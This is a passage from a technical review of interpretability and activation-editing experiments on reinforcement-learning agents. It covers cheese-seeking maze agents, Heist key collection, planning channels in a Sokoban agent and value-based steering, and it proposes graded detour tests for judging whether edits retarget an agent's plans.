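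This agent has no memory, so the exact calculation described earlier would give its chance of arriving. Mini and colleagues already computed the move probabilities required for this calculation when they drew maps of the mouse's behaviour. A reader of their blog post suggested using those probabilities to work out where the mouse ends up in the long run. That would distinguish the mouse in the corridor from the mouse that goes to the corner.

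There are only guesses about how often the mouse arrives. When a reader asked how often the edit could send the mouse to the other corners of the largest mazes, a team member estimated 50% for the top left and about 14% for the bottom right, but said nobody had calculated the rates.

### The fall from 0.9 to 0.3

The published curve uses a version of the edit that set one activation to +2.3 in each of seven channels. Mini and colleagues first traced the route that the mouse tends to follow without the edit, from the start to the top right corner. For every open square in 100 mazes, they counted the steps from that square to the nearest point on the route, then aimed the edit at the square and computed the normalized path probability. This probability averaged about 0.9 for squares on the route and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off it. Farther out it levelled off at around 0.2, which is also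 the value for a mouse that chooses among its five actions at random.

The decline is real, but it is measured against distance from the mouse's habitual route, which can differ greatly from detour depth, as two mazes show. In the first, the habitual route leaves the starting corner upward, and a straight corridor runs 24 squares along the bottom to a dead end. A target at the end of that corridor is 24 steps off the habitual route, but every move toward it brings the mouse closer, so the detour depth is zero. In the second maze, the habitual route goes up six squares, right ten and down six before continuing to the corner. A target at the bottom of that descent is on the habitual route, so its distance on the published curve is zero. However, it is ten squares from the start on the grid and 22 moves away through the maze, and six of those moves take the mouse farther from it.

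A mouse that followed its habit, with only a slight pull toward the edited location, would do well in the second maze and badly in the first. A greedy agent would do the opposite. The published curve pools both kinds of maze, so we can't use it to distinguish an edit that fails when the mouse has to retreat from one that fails when the mouse has to leave its usual route.

As a control, dividing the edited agent's score by the unedited agent's removes part of the habit's effect. The average ratio peaked at about 5 for squares close to the route and declined farther out, but always stayed above 1. A ratio above 1 does not show that the edit made the agent likely to walk straight to the target. Doubling the score of a 20-move route from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the chance of walking straight to the target by about a million, but the chance is still only about 1 in 100 trillion.

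Average scores also fell as mazes got bigger, contrary to an early impression from one maze that larger mazes were easier to steer in. This decline also has several possible causes, because larger mazes have more squares far from the habitual route and longer routes with more retreats.

An analyst could draw a first real detour curve from the same data, without new training, if the data include enough routes that take many steps away from the target. The analyst could sort the squares by the number of such steps, compare only squares with similar route lengths and similar distances from the habitual route, and measure the chance of arriving instead of the direct-route score.

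### The unedited mouse gives up too

Before editing anything, Mini and colleagues asked what makes the mouse choose the cheese over the top right corner. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside its training region and the mouse had to choose between the two at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, which is also the accuracy of always predicting "cheese". A logistic regression on three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was farther from the corner in a straight line, or farther from the fork, either in steps or in a straight line.

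The number of steps and the straight-line distance are hard to separate because they have a correlation of 0.886. Dropping the number of steps lowered the accuracy to 81.9%, and dropping the straight-line distance lowered it to 81.7%. The team were confident that the number of steps affects the mouse's choice, but less confident about the straight-line distance. In all 13 networks they analysed, including this one, the mouse tended to reach the cheese less often when it was more steps away. A longer straight-line distance had the same effect in nine networks, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

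One pair of mazes comes close to a detour test on the unedited agent. The straight-line distances from the fork to the cheese and to the corner are the same in both mazes, but the path from the fork to the cheese is much longer in one. In that maze, the mouse is far less likely to go for the cheese. If the grid distance from the fork to the cheese is also the same, the extra length consists of steps away from the cheese and the steps that make up for them.

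This agent probably reaches real cheese less often as the detour gets longer, at least when the corner is available as an alternative. An edited mouse that abandons its target in a deep pocket might therefore be treating the edited location as it treats real cheese. To check this, the test needs a comparison with real cheese on the test square. It also needs a record of where the failed runs end, because a mouse that stays at the closed end of the pocket has failed in a different way from one that gets out and goes to the corner.

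### Belief or motivation

Mini and colleagues described the eleven channels as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader objected that channel 55 might instead hold the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. The channel changes when the cheese is moved, as such a belief should. On this view, the edit leaves the mouse's goal unchanged and gives it a false belief about the cheese's location.

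Two members of the team replied. One said that different channels seem to start different calculations, each of which makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but the effect of editing channel 42 seemed confined to certain parts of the maze. The other said that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the network draws the mouse toward a spot that normally tracks the cheese. By that definition, changing where the agent takes the cheese to be is one way of changing the motivation. He added that any motivation will turn out to consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation individually.

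The objection seems right about what the edit changes. The mouse treats the edited spot much as it treats cheese, and sometimes ignores it, as one would expect if the network had received false information that cheese was there. The second reply mostly widens the meaning of "motivation" to include such information. Experiments can test the first reply's claim about the network.

If the channels held the agent's entire belief about the cheese's location, an edited mouse would behave exactly like one with real cheese on the same square, and the two success curves would match at every depth. The gap in the direct-route scores is evidence against this. The team thinks that other parts of the network, which they did not find, also track the cheese. During an edit, those parts would still register no cheese at the target. If instead each channel works only under its own conditions, the gap should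 vary with the part of the maze that contains the pocket. Experimenters could check this by building the same pocket in all four quarters of the grid.

The reader also doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. The more complicated an agent's plans are, the harder it is to predict what it will do with a false belief. The team member who answered agreed that retargeting was not a practical way to control advanced AI, and said he was more interested in how training forms motivations. A graded detour tests a small version of the reader's worry, since each step of depth requires the agent to make a longer plan from the same false belief.

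Another reader suggested finding the layer at which the cheese vector stops working, on the theory that the network has begun planning its moves by then. Subtracting the cheese from the input image must work, because that erases the cheese. But a team member recalled that the vector had not really worked at any layer except the one they chose, even at earlier layers. If that is right, the layer where the vector stops working is a poor guide to where planning starts.

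### Later work on the maze agents

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, where many channels correspond to directions. Channel 121 is strongly active when the path to the cheese leads up, if the cheese is in the region where it was placed during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the channel often tracks the path to the top right corner instead. The mouse went up in about 95% of such mazes where the channel was strongly active at the fork, and it usually missed the cheese.

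The post then reports complete runs, which Mini and colleagues had not tested for their edits. In 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with real cheese in the bottom right corner, the unedited mouse found the cheese 40% of the time, and the mouse with channel 121 set to zero found it 52% of the time. The mazes were this small because success on 25 by 25 mazes was extremely low. Even real cheese seldom attracts the mouse to the bottom right of a large maze, so location edits aimed there can be expected to succeed rarely at best. A good location edit could also fail because the network registers the new target halfway through but still ends up with an "up" signal that leads to the corner. Experimenters should therefore begin with target locations where real cheese reliably attracts the mouse.

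Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined one of the agents from Langosco and colleagues on a few hand-made maps. With no cheese on the map, it moved up with a probability of more than 80%. To test whether it simply preferred going up, they gave it a choice between up and left on a map where the route to the top right corner went left. It went left with 96% probability. That move took the mouse farther from the corner, so this agent can apparently move away from its habitual target in order to reach it. This is one decision on one map, but it makes it less likely that the agent is simply greedy. To test whether the corner was a stopping point on the way to the cheese, they put the mouse in the corner and the cheese at the bottom left. The mouse had less than a 10% chance of moving toward the cheese.

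*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a new version of the environment, called Cheese in the Corner. All its mazes are the same size, and it places wall blocks at random instead of carving a maze without loops. Random blocks usually leave several routes and some open floor, so the pocket layouts used in detour tests would differ less from the mazes the agents trained on. This makes the environment attractive for those tests. Random blocks can also seal off the cheese, so experimenters would have to check that each target is reachable.

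### A Heist agent with several targets

Later researchers extended this approach to Heist, a related game in which the agent collects blue, green and red keys in that order, opens the matching locks and takes a gem. Langosco and colleagues had already used a modified version of Heist to train agents that gathered keys they did not need. The newer agent has a smaller network with five convolutional layers, and it goes for the blue key first about 93% of the time even when the map has no locks.

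The same channels respond to all the objects, at different levels of activation, and the researchers did not find a separate set for each one. As the agent collects objects, strongly negative activations in the regions around them rise toward zero. This suggested the very crude edit of adding the same number to every activation in a layer. In a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm, adding 4.8 in the fourth convolutional layer made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. The best result for the gem was 50%, from an edit to the first layer.

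This edit selects among objects that the agent can see, whereas Mini and colleagues aimed theirs at empty squares. Once the Heist agent has switched to the green key, the rest of the network can get the key's location from the picture, just as a maze agent's network can when real cheese is on the test square. But to reach any object in the cross-shaped maze, the agent only has to choose the correct arm, so a greedy agent could have produced the same results.

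A second edit set the activations to zero in every region that the researchers wanted the agent to avoid. In the cross-shaped maze, the agent then always went to the one arm they had not edited. It still avoided the edited regions when they shuffled the objects among the arms, so the edit works by keeping the agent out of particular places. In a detour test, if the way out of a pocket runs through an edited region, the agent may stay inside because of the edit, even if it could otherwise have planned the retreat.

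## Editing the plan of a Sokoban agent

Nobody has shown that the maze agent plans a route before it moves, so there may have been no planner for the location edits to affect. Researchers have found a planned route inside a different agent, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They can read the route from the network's activations and change those activations to make the agent take another route. This is a plan edit, a change to the network's internal record of its planned route.

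### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box is on a marked target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. To push a box to the right, the player has to stand on its left, so moving a box closer to its target often starts with walking away from the target to get behind the box.

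Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the agent, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. It had no simulator of the game or search procedure and learned from reward alone. The usual version has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. Every layer has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. This memory carries over from tick to tick and from move to move, so DRC can keep improving a plan while it walks, whereas the maze agent had to compute each move from scratch.

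The memory also lets the experimenter give the agent time to think. In a thinking step, the agent sees the board but must stand still while the network runs for three more ticks. In one trained copy of DRC, six thinking steps at the start raised the share of levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium difficulty and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, found that the agent gains some thinking time by pacing around on harder levels. They also found that when given extra thinking steps, it places the first three boxes later but the fourth sooner, as expected if the extra time prevents short-sighted pushes. In a detour test, pacing would look like pointless steps away from the target, and each pace out and back uses two moves. An agent that was still computing its route could therefore exceed a limit of 1.5 times the shortest path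 and fail the test.

### Reading the route

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent on 8 by 8 boards with four boxes and four targets. They looked for two pieces of information about each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square again, and from which direction. The second is whether it will push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never.

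They trained linear probes to extract the answers. A linear probe is a simple classifier. For each possible answer, the probes here multiply the 32 numbers for a square by 32 weights and add up the results, then pick the answer with the highest total. A linear probe is too simple to work out a route, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already in the memory. They scored the probes by F1, which reaches 1 only if a probe finds every true case and raises no false alarms. In the second layer, the probes scored 0.91 to 0.93 on each of the four directions for boxes and about 0.82 for the agent's own steps. Probes given only what was on the square scored zero on three of the four directions.

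The answers form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The routes grow over the first few ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the team added a wall across a planned route mid-game, the agent formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent sometimes switched to the shortcut and sometimes kept the old route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. The examples are hand-picked, but they are a reason to apply a plan edit from the first tick, before there is a complete route to displace.

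### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the agent uses this record, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either of two paths. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either of two routes. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

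The edit changes the agent's memory at chosen squares by adding the probe's weights for a particular answer. On the short route, the team added the weights for "never" at every step of the game. On the first square of the long route, they added the weights for the desired direction until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the whole level by the long route.

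| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, real edit | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random edit | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, real edit | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random edit | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Box edits in the third layer show the widest gap between real and random edits in the table, at 76.5 points, even though the box edits look weaker. In most of the other cases, random edits sent the agent the long way surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short path can turn the agent away from it.

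The team also varied the strength of the edit by multiplying the added weights by different constants. Edits that were too weak failed, presumably because they hardly changed the record, and edits that were too strong failed because they pushed the activations far outside their range in training. Marking two or three squares of the long route instead of one helped the weak edits and harmed the strong ones. This could distort a detour test. If the experimenter marks more squares in deeper layouts, the total disturbance increases with depth, and a strong edit may start to fail for that reason alone.

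When the team left out the "never" marks, success fell in both types of level, but much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The path edit therefore seems to work largely by blocking the short path, much like the Heist edit that kept an agent out of certain regions. But the team had marked only the first square of the long path, and the network filled in the rest. A trained planner can evidently complete a route from an edited fragment, which the maze experiments did not show.

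Bush and colleagues did not measure whether the long routes included any away steps. This would be easy to work out for the Agent-Shortcut levels. If both paths start and end on the same squares, then by the equation L = D + 2*a*, every two extra moves on the longer path mean one extra away step. Plotting success against the number of extra away steps for the 25 designs would give a small success curve for a plan edit without any new training.

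### Corridors that punish a short-sighted push

The nearest thing to a graded detour in this work is a set of levels with no edit at all. Bush and colleagues built corridors with a target on the entrance square and a box just outside it. The agent starts next to that box, ready to push it onto the target. A second box and target are at the far end. Here is a simplified level of this kind, where A is the agent, B a box, T a target and # a wall:

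```
# # # # # # # # # #
# . . . # # # # # #
# . . . # # # # # #
# . A B T . . B T #
# . . . # # # # # #
# # # # # # # # # #
```

If the agent steps right, it pushes the first box onto a target, which normally earns a reward. But the box then permanently blocks the corridor, because the agent can't get past it or pull it out. The agent has to walk below the box instead, push it up one square, go along the corridor and push the second box onto its target. Then it comes back for the first box. This takes 19 moves, and each extra square of corridor adds two.

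The team made four copies of each level, with corridors of length 2, 6, 10 and 14, then rotated and reflected them all. They report designing eight levels by hand and ending up with 80 of each length, but eight levels would give 64, so one of the figures must be wrong. They ran the agent with zero to five thinking steps before its first move.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels | Extra ticks |
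|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 14 | 3 | 9 |

The results give one success curve for each amount of thinking time. With no thinking, success drops below half somewhere between lengths 2 and 6. One thinking step moves that point to between 6 and 10, and two steps move it to between 10 and 14. Each step therefore lets the agent handle roughly four more squares of corridor. Because the team tested only four lengths, the true figure could be anywhere from just under three to just under six, assuming every step adds the same number.

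In five examples with corridors of length 14, the probes show that the agent begins the wait planning to push the near box straight onto the target. Over the next few steps, a planned path grows backward from the far end of the corridor. When the path reaches the entrance, the agent changes its planned push and moves the box out of the way. The agent failed all five levels without thinking steps and solved them all with five thinking steps.

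The evidence has two weaknesses. Each row of the table covers only eight or ten different layouts, counting rotated copies as one, so a success rate near 50% could be off by 15 percentage points or more. Longer corridors also have more turns, because the board is only eight squares wide and a corridor of 14 has to bend. These bends may slow the search as much as distance does.

### How a corridor differs from a pocket

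A greedy agent fails both layouts because each has a move that looks like progress but is wrong. In the corridor, the correct first push moves the near box from one square away from the target to two.

But the size of that first retreat is the same at every corridor length. A longer corridor increases the distance between the harmful push and the reason not to make it. In pockets, the retreat itself gets longer and includes more tempting choices, whereas a corridor has one decisive choice, at the start. If the agent had a constant chance of going wrong at that choice, its success would not depend on corridor length. The fall in success with length is therefore better evidence of a planning horizon than a similar fall in pockets would be.

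Mistakes also have different consequences in pockets and corridors. An agent that steps toward the closed end of a pocket can try again if the move limit allows. An agent that pushes a box into the mouth of a corridor can't recover, even with a higher limit. A wrong step in a pocket also gives an agent with memory three more ticks of computation, so an agent that would fail a corridor because it had too little time to compute might solve a pocket of similar length after some aimless moves.

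Thinking steps would be useful in a detour test on any agent with memory. Suppose an edited agent stays in a pocket when it has to move at once but walks straight out after standing still for three steps. In that case the network can compute the route, but the agent had started moving before the computation was finished. If no amount of waiting helps, the experimenter has to look for another cause. The number of thinking steps an agent needs is hard to compare between networks, though. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the same kind of probe to four recurrent Sokoban agents with between one and eight layers. The agents solved nearly the same share of levels, but the shallower ones seemed to do less planning within each step and to continue it over later steps.

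*SokoBench* (2026) has since also used Sokoban corridors of graded length to test language models. A language model can write out its reasoning before it moves, so the natural counterpart of thinking steps would be the amount of text it is allowed to write.

### Edits in place of thinking time

Bush and colleagues next tested whether an edit could replace the extra thinking steps. They made 200 more levels from 25 designs, again with a tempting push at the entrance to a corridor, and called them Cutoff levels. The unaided agent solved none of them, but with enough thinking steps it solved the vast majority. It could in principle have gained the time by pacing back and forth, but evidently it did not.

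They tried two edits, separately and together. The box edit marked the near box with the direction that would push it out of the way. The agent edit marked the entrance square with an arrow into the corridor, as if the agent planned to walk there. They renewed the marks at every tick until the agent had moved the near box. Both edits let the agent solve levels that it otherwise always failed, with no thinking time.

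The agent edit is the more informative of the two because it leaves more of the planning to the network. The box edit directly supplies the right push. The agent edit specifies only that the agent's path goes through a particular square, so the network still has to work out that a box there would be in the way. In the second layer, the agent edit was highly successful, while the box edit did no better than random edits. In the third layer, the box edit was much more successful than the agent edit. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network checks for conflicts between plans in the second layer, or between the second and third, and that the third layer updates the box routes without making that check.

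A detour test of plan edits has to account for how much of the route the edit supplies. If the experimenter marks every square of the way out of a pocket, an agent that follows the marks shows that it obeys its internal record of a route, but not that it can plan one. If the experimenter marks only the mouth of the pocket, the agent has to plan the route to the mouth and from there to the target. The fair measure of depth is therefore the part of the retreat that the edit leaves unmarked.

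### How a route grows

Probes show that the network represents a route but not how it builds one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked this out partly by examining the weights of the trained copy whose thinking-time results appear above. They inspected all 96 of its memory channels, each of which holds one number per square. In 59 of them, which they called path channels, the numbers correspond to future moves. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves from ten to about fifty steps ahead. This separation lets the network plan two pushes in different directions from the same square.

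The team checked the labels by erasing the information each path channel carried over from the previous step, so the network had to recompute it from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels.

In another test on 10,000 positions, editing the path channels for boxes and the agent together successfully changed the agent's next move 88.1% of the time. Editing the agent's channels alone worked 53.2% of the time, and a probe-based edit of the agent's path worked 20.7% of the time. The last two rates are lower than the 90% or more in the Agent-Shortcut levels because the agent's channels affect its next move only when it isn't pushing a box. The 10,000 positions included many pushes, while the Agent-Shortcut levels tested a choice between two walks.

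The route begins as a few short fragments, formed when filters that respond to the picture of the board switch on path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent. Other filters, the plan extension kernels, then lengthen each fragment. A convolution reaches only neighbouring squares, so each one can extend a fragment by at most one square, but three layers and three ticks allow several squares per move. On one 20-by-20 board, the fragments grew by 7 to 10 squares within the first four steps, or about two squares a step. That is slower than the four squares per thinking step in the corridors, but the networks and boards were different.

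The kernels that continue a fragment in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn it, so the plan turns mainly when it can't go straight on. This supports the suspicion that bends made the long corridors harder.

Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels. When a fragment runs into a wall, the same kernels that extended it carry the negative number back along it and erase the last few steps. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this on a maze-like board, where a route growing backward from the target went straight on at a junction, turned once and hit a wall. The route shrank back to the junction, and the other branch then grew and met the route coming from the box. When the team forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the route continued through the wall and the agent's plan became impossible.

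The researchers repeated the test on cases from 512 levels where a planned step had faded next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels and 48.9% for the short-range ones. The short-range figure is lower partly because those channels also carry negative numbers for other purposes, such as a competition in which the strongest direction on a square suppresses the rest.

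A planner that works like this can handle a pocket. It would extend a route from the target until it reached the closed end, then erase that route, leaving room for one that goes around. The agent would not have to walk into the dead end to discover it. But the planner has to extend and erase the dead branch before it can settle on the detour, so tempting dead ends should add thinking time in proportion to their length.

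### Where long plans fade

The network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the walls around the edge. It has a second limit on larger boards. Taufeeque and colleagues built zig-zag levels, in which the route runs back and forth along parallel alleys, and enlarged them by adding more alleys and making the alleys longer. The agent solved every size up to 15 by 15 and none larger. It solved the maze-like board at 20 by 20, but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40.

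The reason is visible in the path channels, where the numbers shrink as the plan gets longer. On the largest board, the plan never extends more than 10 to 15 squares, even after 50 steps. More thinking would not have extended it further. As a simple illustration, if each new square had 90% of the strength of the one before and a plan needed 20% of its original strength to affect the agent, the plan would stop at 15 squares, however many ticks it got. If each square kept 94%, the plan would reach 26.

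To make the network extend plans slightly more strongly, the team multiplied the recurrent weights that update its memory by 1.2, without any training. The agent then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and the maze-like board up to 40 by 40. If the number of alleys grows in proportion to their length, the length of a route grows with the area of the board, so the longest zig-zag route the agent could manage became nearly three times as long.

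A larger factor can do harm. At 1.4, the plan on the 40 by 40 board got stuck in a loop, while the activations elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step. (One passage of the paper also gives 1.4 as the factor behind the 40 by 40 result, but the detailed results give 1.2.) The fading that limits the reach of good plans may also help to clear away bad ones.

The network's output layer fits only the board size used in training, so for large boards the team replaced it with a small probe that picks the same move as the original 77.9% of the time. This substitute could also have caused some of the failures on large boards, but it can't explain why strengthening the plans made the failures disappear.

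These results suggest that a detour test can try two ways of helping an agent that fails at great depth, which are adding thinking steps and slightly increasing the recurrent weights. If thinking steps help, the route was growing too slowly. If only the weight increase helps, the route was fading before it was complete. Success with either would show that the edit had worked and that the agent had failed because of the planner's limited reach. The trained reference agents should get the same help, since they presumably have the same limits.

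### Routes that race, and activations as values

DRC usually takes the shortest route. To test whether it does so by comparing lengths, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level with two routes from a box to its target, one of 13 squares and one of 7. At the start, they wrote both routes into the network's memory, each two squares short of complete. The network extended both to the target, but the longer one arrived with higher activation, suppressed the shorter one, and became the agent's route. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, the agent took the shorter one.

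The team concludes that the agent picks a plan that connects quickly, whatever its length. Short routes normally connect first because they have fewer squares. The evidence comes from one level, and when the gaps were equal, the result depended on how strongly the final squares connected. Still, it suggests that a plan edit can make the agent accept a long detour by giving the right route a head start. It also suggests that an unaided agent can fail when an inferior route connects first, because a better route that needs more ticks may never be completed.

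Taufeeque and colleagues argue that path activations resemble values. In reinforcement learning, an action's value is an estimate of the reward that will follow from taking it in a given situation. Targets produce positive activations in the path channels, and obstacles produce negative ones. The kernels spread both along the route, and the agent follows the direction with the highest activation. On this reading, marking a square with an arrow raises the value of one particular push or step.

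The path activations only partly resemble true values. The agent lost 0.1 points for every move in training, so a true value would be lower for a longer route. The path activations don't seem to include this penalty, and the preference for short routes comes from the race instead. The fading on large boards stops the agent from completing a route at all, but it doesn't rank a long route below a short one. The competition between directions is also biased, so two equally good routes can have unequal strengths.

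The team takes the planning process and these learned values as proof that mesa-optimizers exist, meaning trained systems that pursue a goal through their own search. The evidence for an internal search is strong. Whether the numbers count as values depends more on definition, since each rates a single move on a single square and none represents how good it is to reach a particular place. Other researchers have edited values more directly, in agents that learn an explicit estimate of future reward.

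### The targets stay the same

None of these edits gives the Sokoban agent a new final target. In the Shortcut and Cutoff levels, an edit counts as a success only if the boxes end up on the targets marked on the board. The head start changes which route the agent takes, and stronger recurrent weights lengthen the routes that the planner can complete. A high success rate for any of these edits therefore shows control over the agent's route or over how long a route it can plan, but leaves open whether the agent would plan its way to an edited target.

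DRC would be a good agent for this test. Eight of its channels respond mainly to targets, so an experimenter could activate them at an empty floor square, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese channels. That might not be enough, because the filters that produce the first fragments of a route take the picture as input, and the picture would show only bare floor. The experimenter could also plant a fragment of path leading into the square. The path channels would then show, before the agent moved, whether a route had begun to grow from the false target and, if so, whether it had reached a box, faded on the way or been displaced by a route from a real target.

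## Editing values and action preferences

An agent can get round a wall without storing a route, by estimating the value of each square and repeatedly stepping to the best neighbour. A value edit changes the network's internal estimate of how good a state or action is. An action-bias edit is cruder and raises the probability of certain moves wherever the agent is. To get an agent out of a pocket, either kind of edit has to favour steps away from the new target on squares that may be a long walk from it.

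### How value spreads from a target

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the target and nothing otherwise, and each move before the reward multiplies its worth by a discount of 0.9. A square *n* moves from the target then has a value of 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.9 for a square next to the target and 0.08 for one 24 moves away. To compute these values, a program starts with 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. It then goes over the map repeatedly and gives every other square *s* 0.9 times the highest value among its open neighbours *s*′:

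V(*s*) = 0.9 × max V(*s*′)

Each pass carries value one square farther, and only through open squares. In the pocket with k = 8, value needs 24 passes to get round the walls to the agent. The open square just beyond the end wall is two columns from the agent and has a value of 0.81, while the agent's own square has 0.08. The best neighbour is always a step on a shortest route, so the agent can leave the pocket just by comparing neighbours. (The Sokoban agent's path activations, which resemble values, spread from the targets in a similar way.)

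Raising the value of the target square alone does much less. Suppose the agent learned to walk to a lamp in the top right corner, and the experimenter raises the value of one square near the bottom. The agent will step onto that square if it comes next to it, but everywhere else it will still follow the old values to the lamp. Spreading the new value by grid distance, ignoring walls, makes the edit affect more squares but also makes the agent greedy. In the k = 8 pocket, the starting square then has a value of 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and the first square of the retreat has 0.59, so the agent keeps returning to the closed end.

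Some networks take both the current state and the goal as inputs, so they recompute the value of every square when the target changes. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) covers these networks as universal value function approximators. The agents in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) work this way. Their network receives only the coordinates of a square and of the goal, and the agent usually makes the move that leads to the square with the highest estimated value. An experimenter can set a new target by changing the goal's two coordinates. But the network gets no information about the walls, so its values can follow the open paths only if the walls stay where they were in training.

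To steer an agent, an edit has to change how neighbouring squares or possible moves compare. A single value for the agent's current situation is not enough to determine which way it should go. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) gives the example of a fork with two equally distant goals, which have the same value but require opposite moves. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of "value neurons" in language models, whose activations track the reward the model can expect from its current state. Increasing these activations would probably not send an agent anywhere in particular.

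Editing a whole region can change an agent's route. The agent in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) is drawn to places whose internal representations resemble the goal's. When the researchers gave every state in one of four rooms the opposite of the goal's representation, the agent found other paths to the goal. The same attraction also drew it to the nearest region that resembled the goal, even when there was a shorter path to the goal itself. An edit that raises values too broadly could create similar false targets.

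### Weak guidance on long routes

Even perfect values guide an agent less when the route is long, because the values of correct and wrong steps are closer together. In the pocket with k = 0, the path to the target is 8 moves long. A correct first step leaves 7 moves and a wrong one leaves 9, so their values differ by 0.9⁷ − 0.9⁹, or 0.091. In the pocket with k = 8, the path is 24 moves long, and the difference is 0.9²³ − 0.9²⁵, or 0.017.

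| Moves to the target | Value after a right step | Value after a wrong step | Gap | Chance of the right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.478 | 0.387 | 0.091 | 86% |
| 16 | 0.206 | 0.167 | 0.039 | 69% |
| 24 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.017 | 58% |

The last column is for a noisy agent that chooses between one right and one wrong step, each with probability proportional to exp(value/0.05). It errs most often at the start of the route, and in a pocket the whole retreat takes place there.

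Still, weak guidance in the right direction gets an agent out of a pocket much faster than a pull in the wrong direction. Assuming no moves are wasted against walls, this agent needs about 24 moves on average to back out of the eight-square corridor in the k = 8 pocket, while the noisy greedy agent, which steps toward the target four times out of five, would need about 58,000. A shrinking gap alone should therefore add some moves but seldom trap an agent unless the move limit is tight.

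Real networks also make errors in the values themselves. Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, worked out the consequences for an agent on a line that pays 1 for every move, without a discount. They assumed random errors in proportion to the value, with a standard deviation of σ times its size. At a distance of T squares, the agent steps the wrong way with probability

Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

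where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, that is 4% at 8 squares and 28% at 24. Their remedy is to choose a waypoint first and then a step toward it, because distant waypoints differ more in value than neighbouring squares do. With waypoints six squares away, the chance of a wrong step at 24 squares falls to 1% or less.

Waypoints also help in practice. In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025), a method without waypoints succeeded 16% of the time on a large simulated maze, compared with 55% for one that judged each move by its progress toward a waypoint and 90% for Park and colleagues' two-level method. In a detour test, an experimenter could aim the edit first at the mouth of the pocket and then at the target. This would probably raise success for the same reason, but the edit would also supply part of the route.

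Training on distant goals can make an agent less responsive to its goal. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) used a perfect planner to give trained agents a series of nearby waypoints, so that every agent faced equally short trips. Agents that had learned by imitation did much worse if their training goals had been far away. The drop was smaller for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that a distant goal reveals little about the next move, since many first moves can lead to it, so the network learns to rely less on the goal. They measured this directly and found that the networks' actions became less sensitive to changes in the goal and more sensitive to the current state.

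A network that relies little on its goal input may also respond weakly to an edit of that input, which is another reason to train the edited agent and the reference agents in the same way. Keeping the total path length constant across depths also helps, because the gap in value between a right and a wrong step depends only on how many moves remain. If success still falls with depth, the discount is not the reason. The discount also should not matter to an agent that responds to ratios of values instead of differences, because a right step is worth about 1.23 times as much as a wrong one at every distance.

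### Values that language-model agents don't act on

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for values inside three open-weight language models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The models had to cross 5 by 5 grids in at most 24 steps. Each model saw only the four squares around it, but the prompt listed everything it had seen so far. Over 1,400 maps, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal 13% of the time, GPT-OSS-20B 55% and Qwen2.5-32B 58%. In many runs, including 81% of Qwen2.5-7B's, the model got into a loop, going back and forth between the same two moves.

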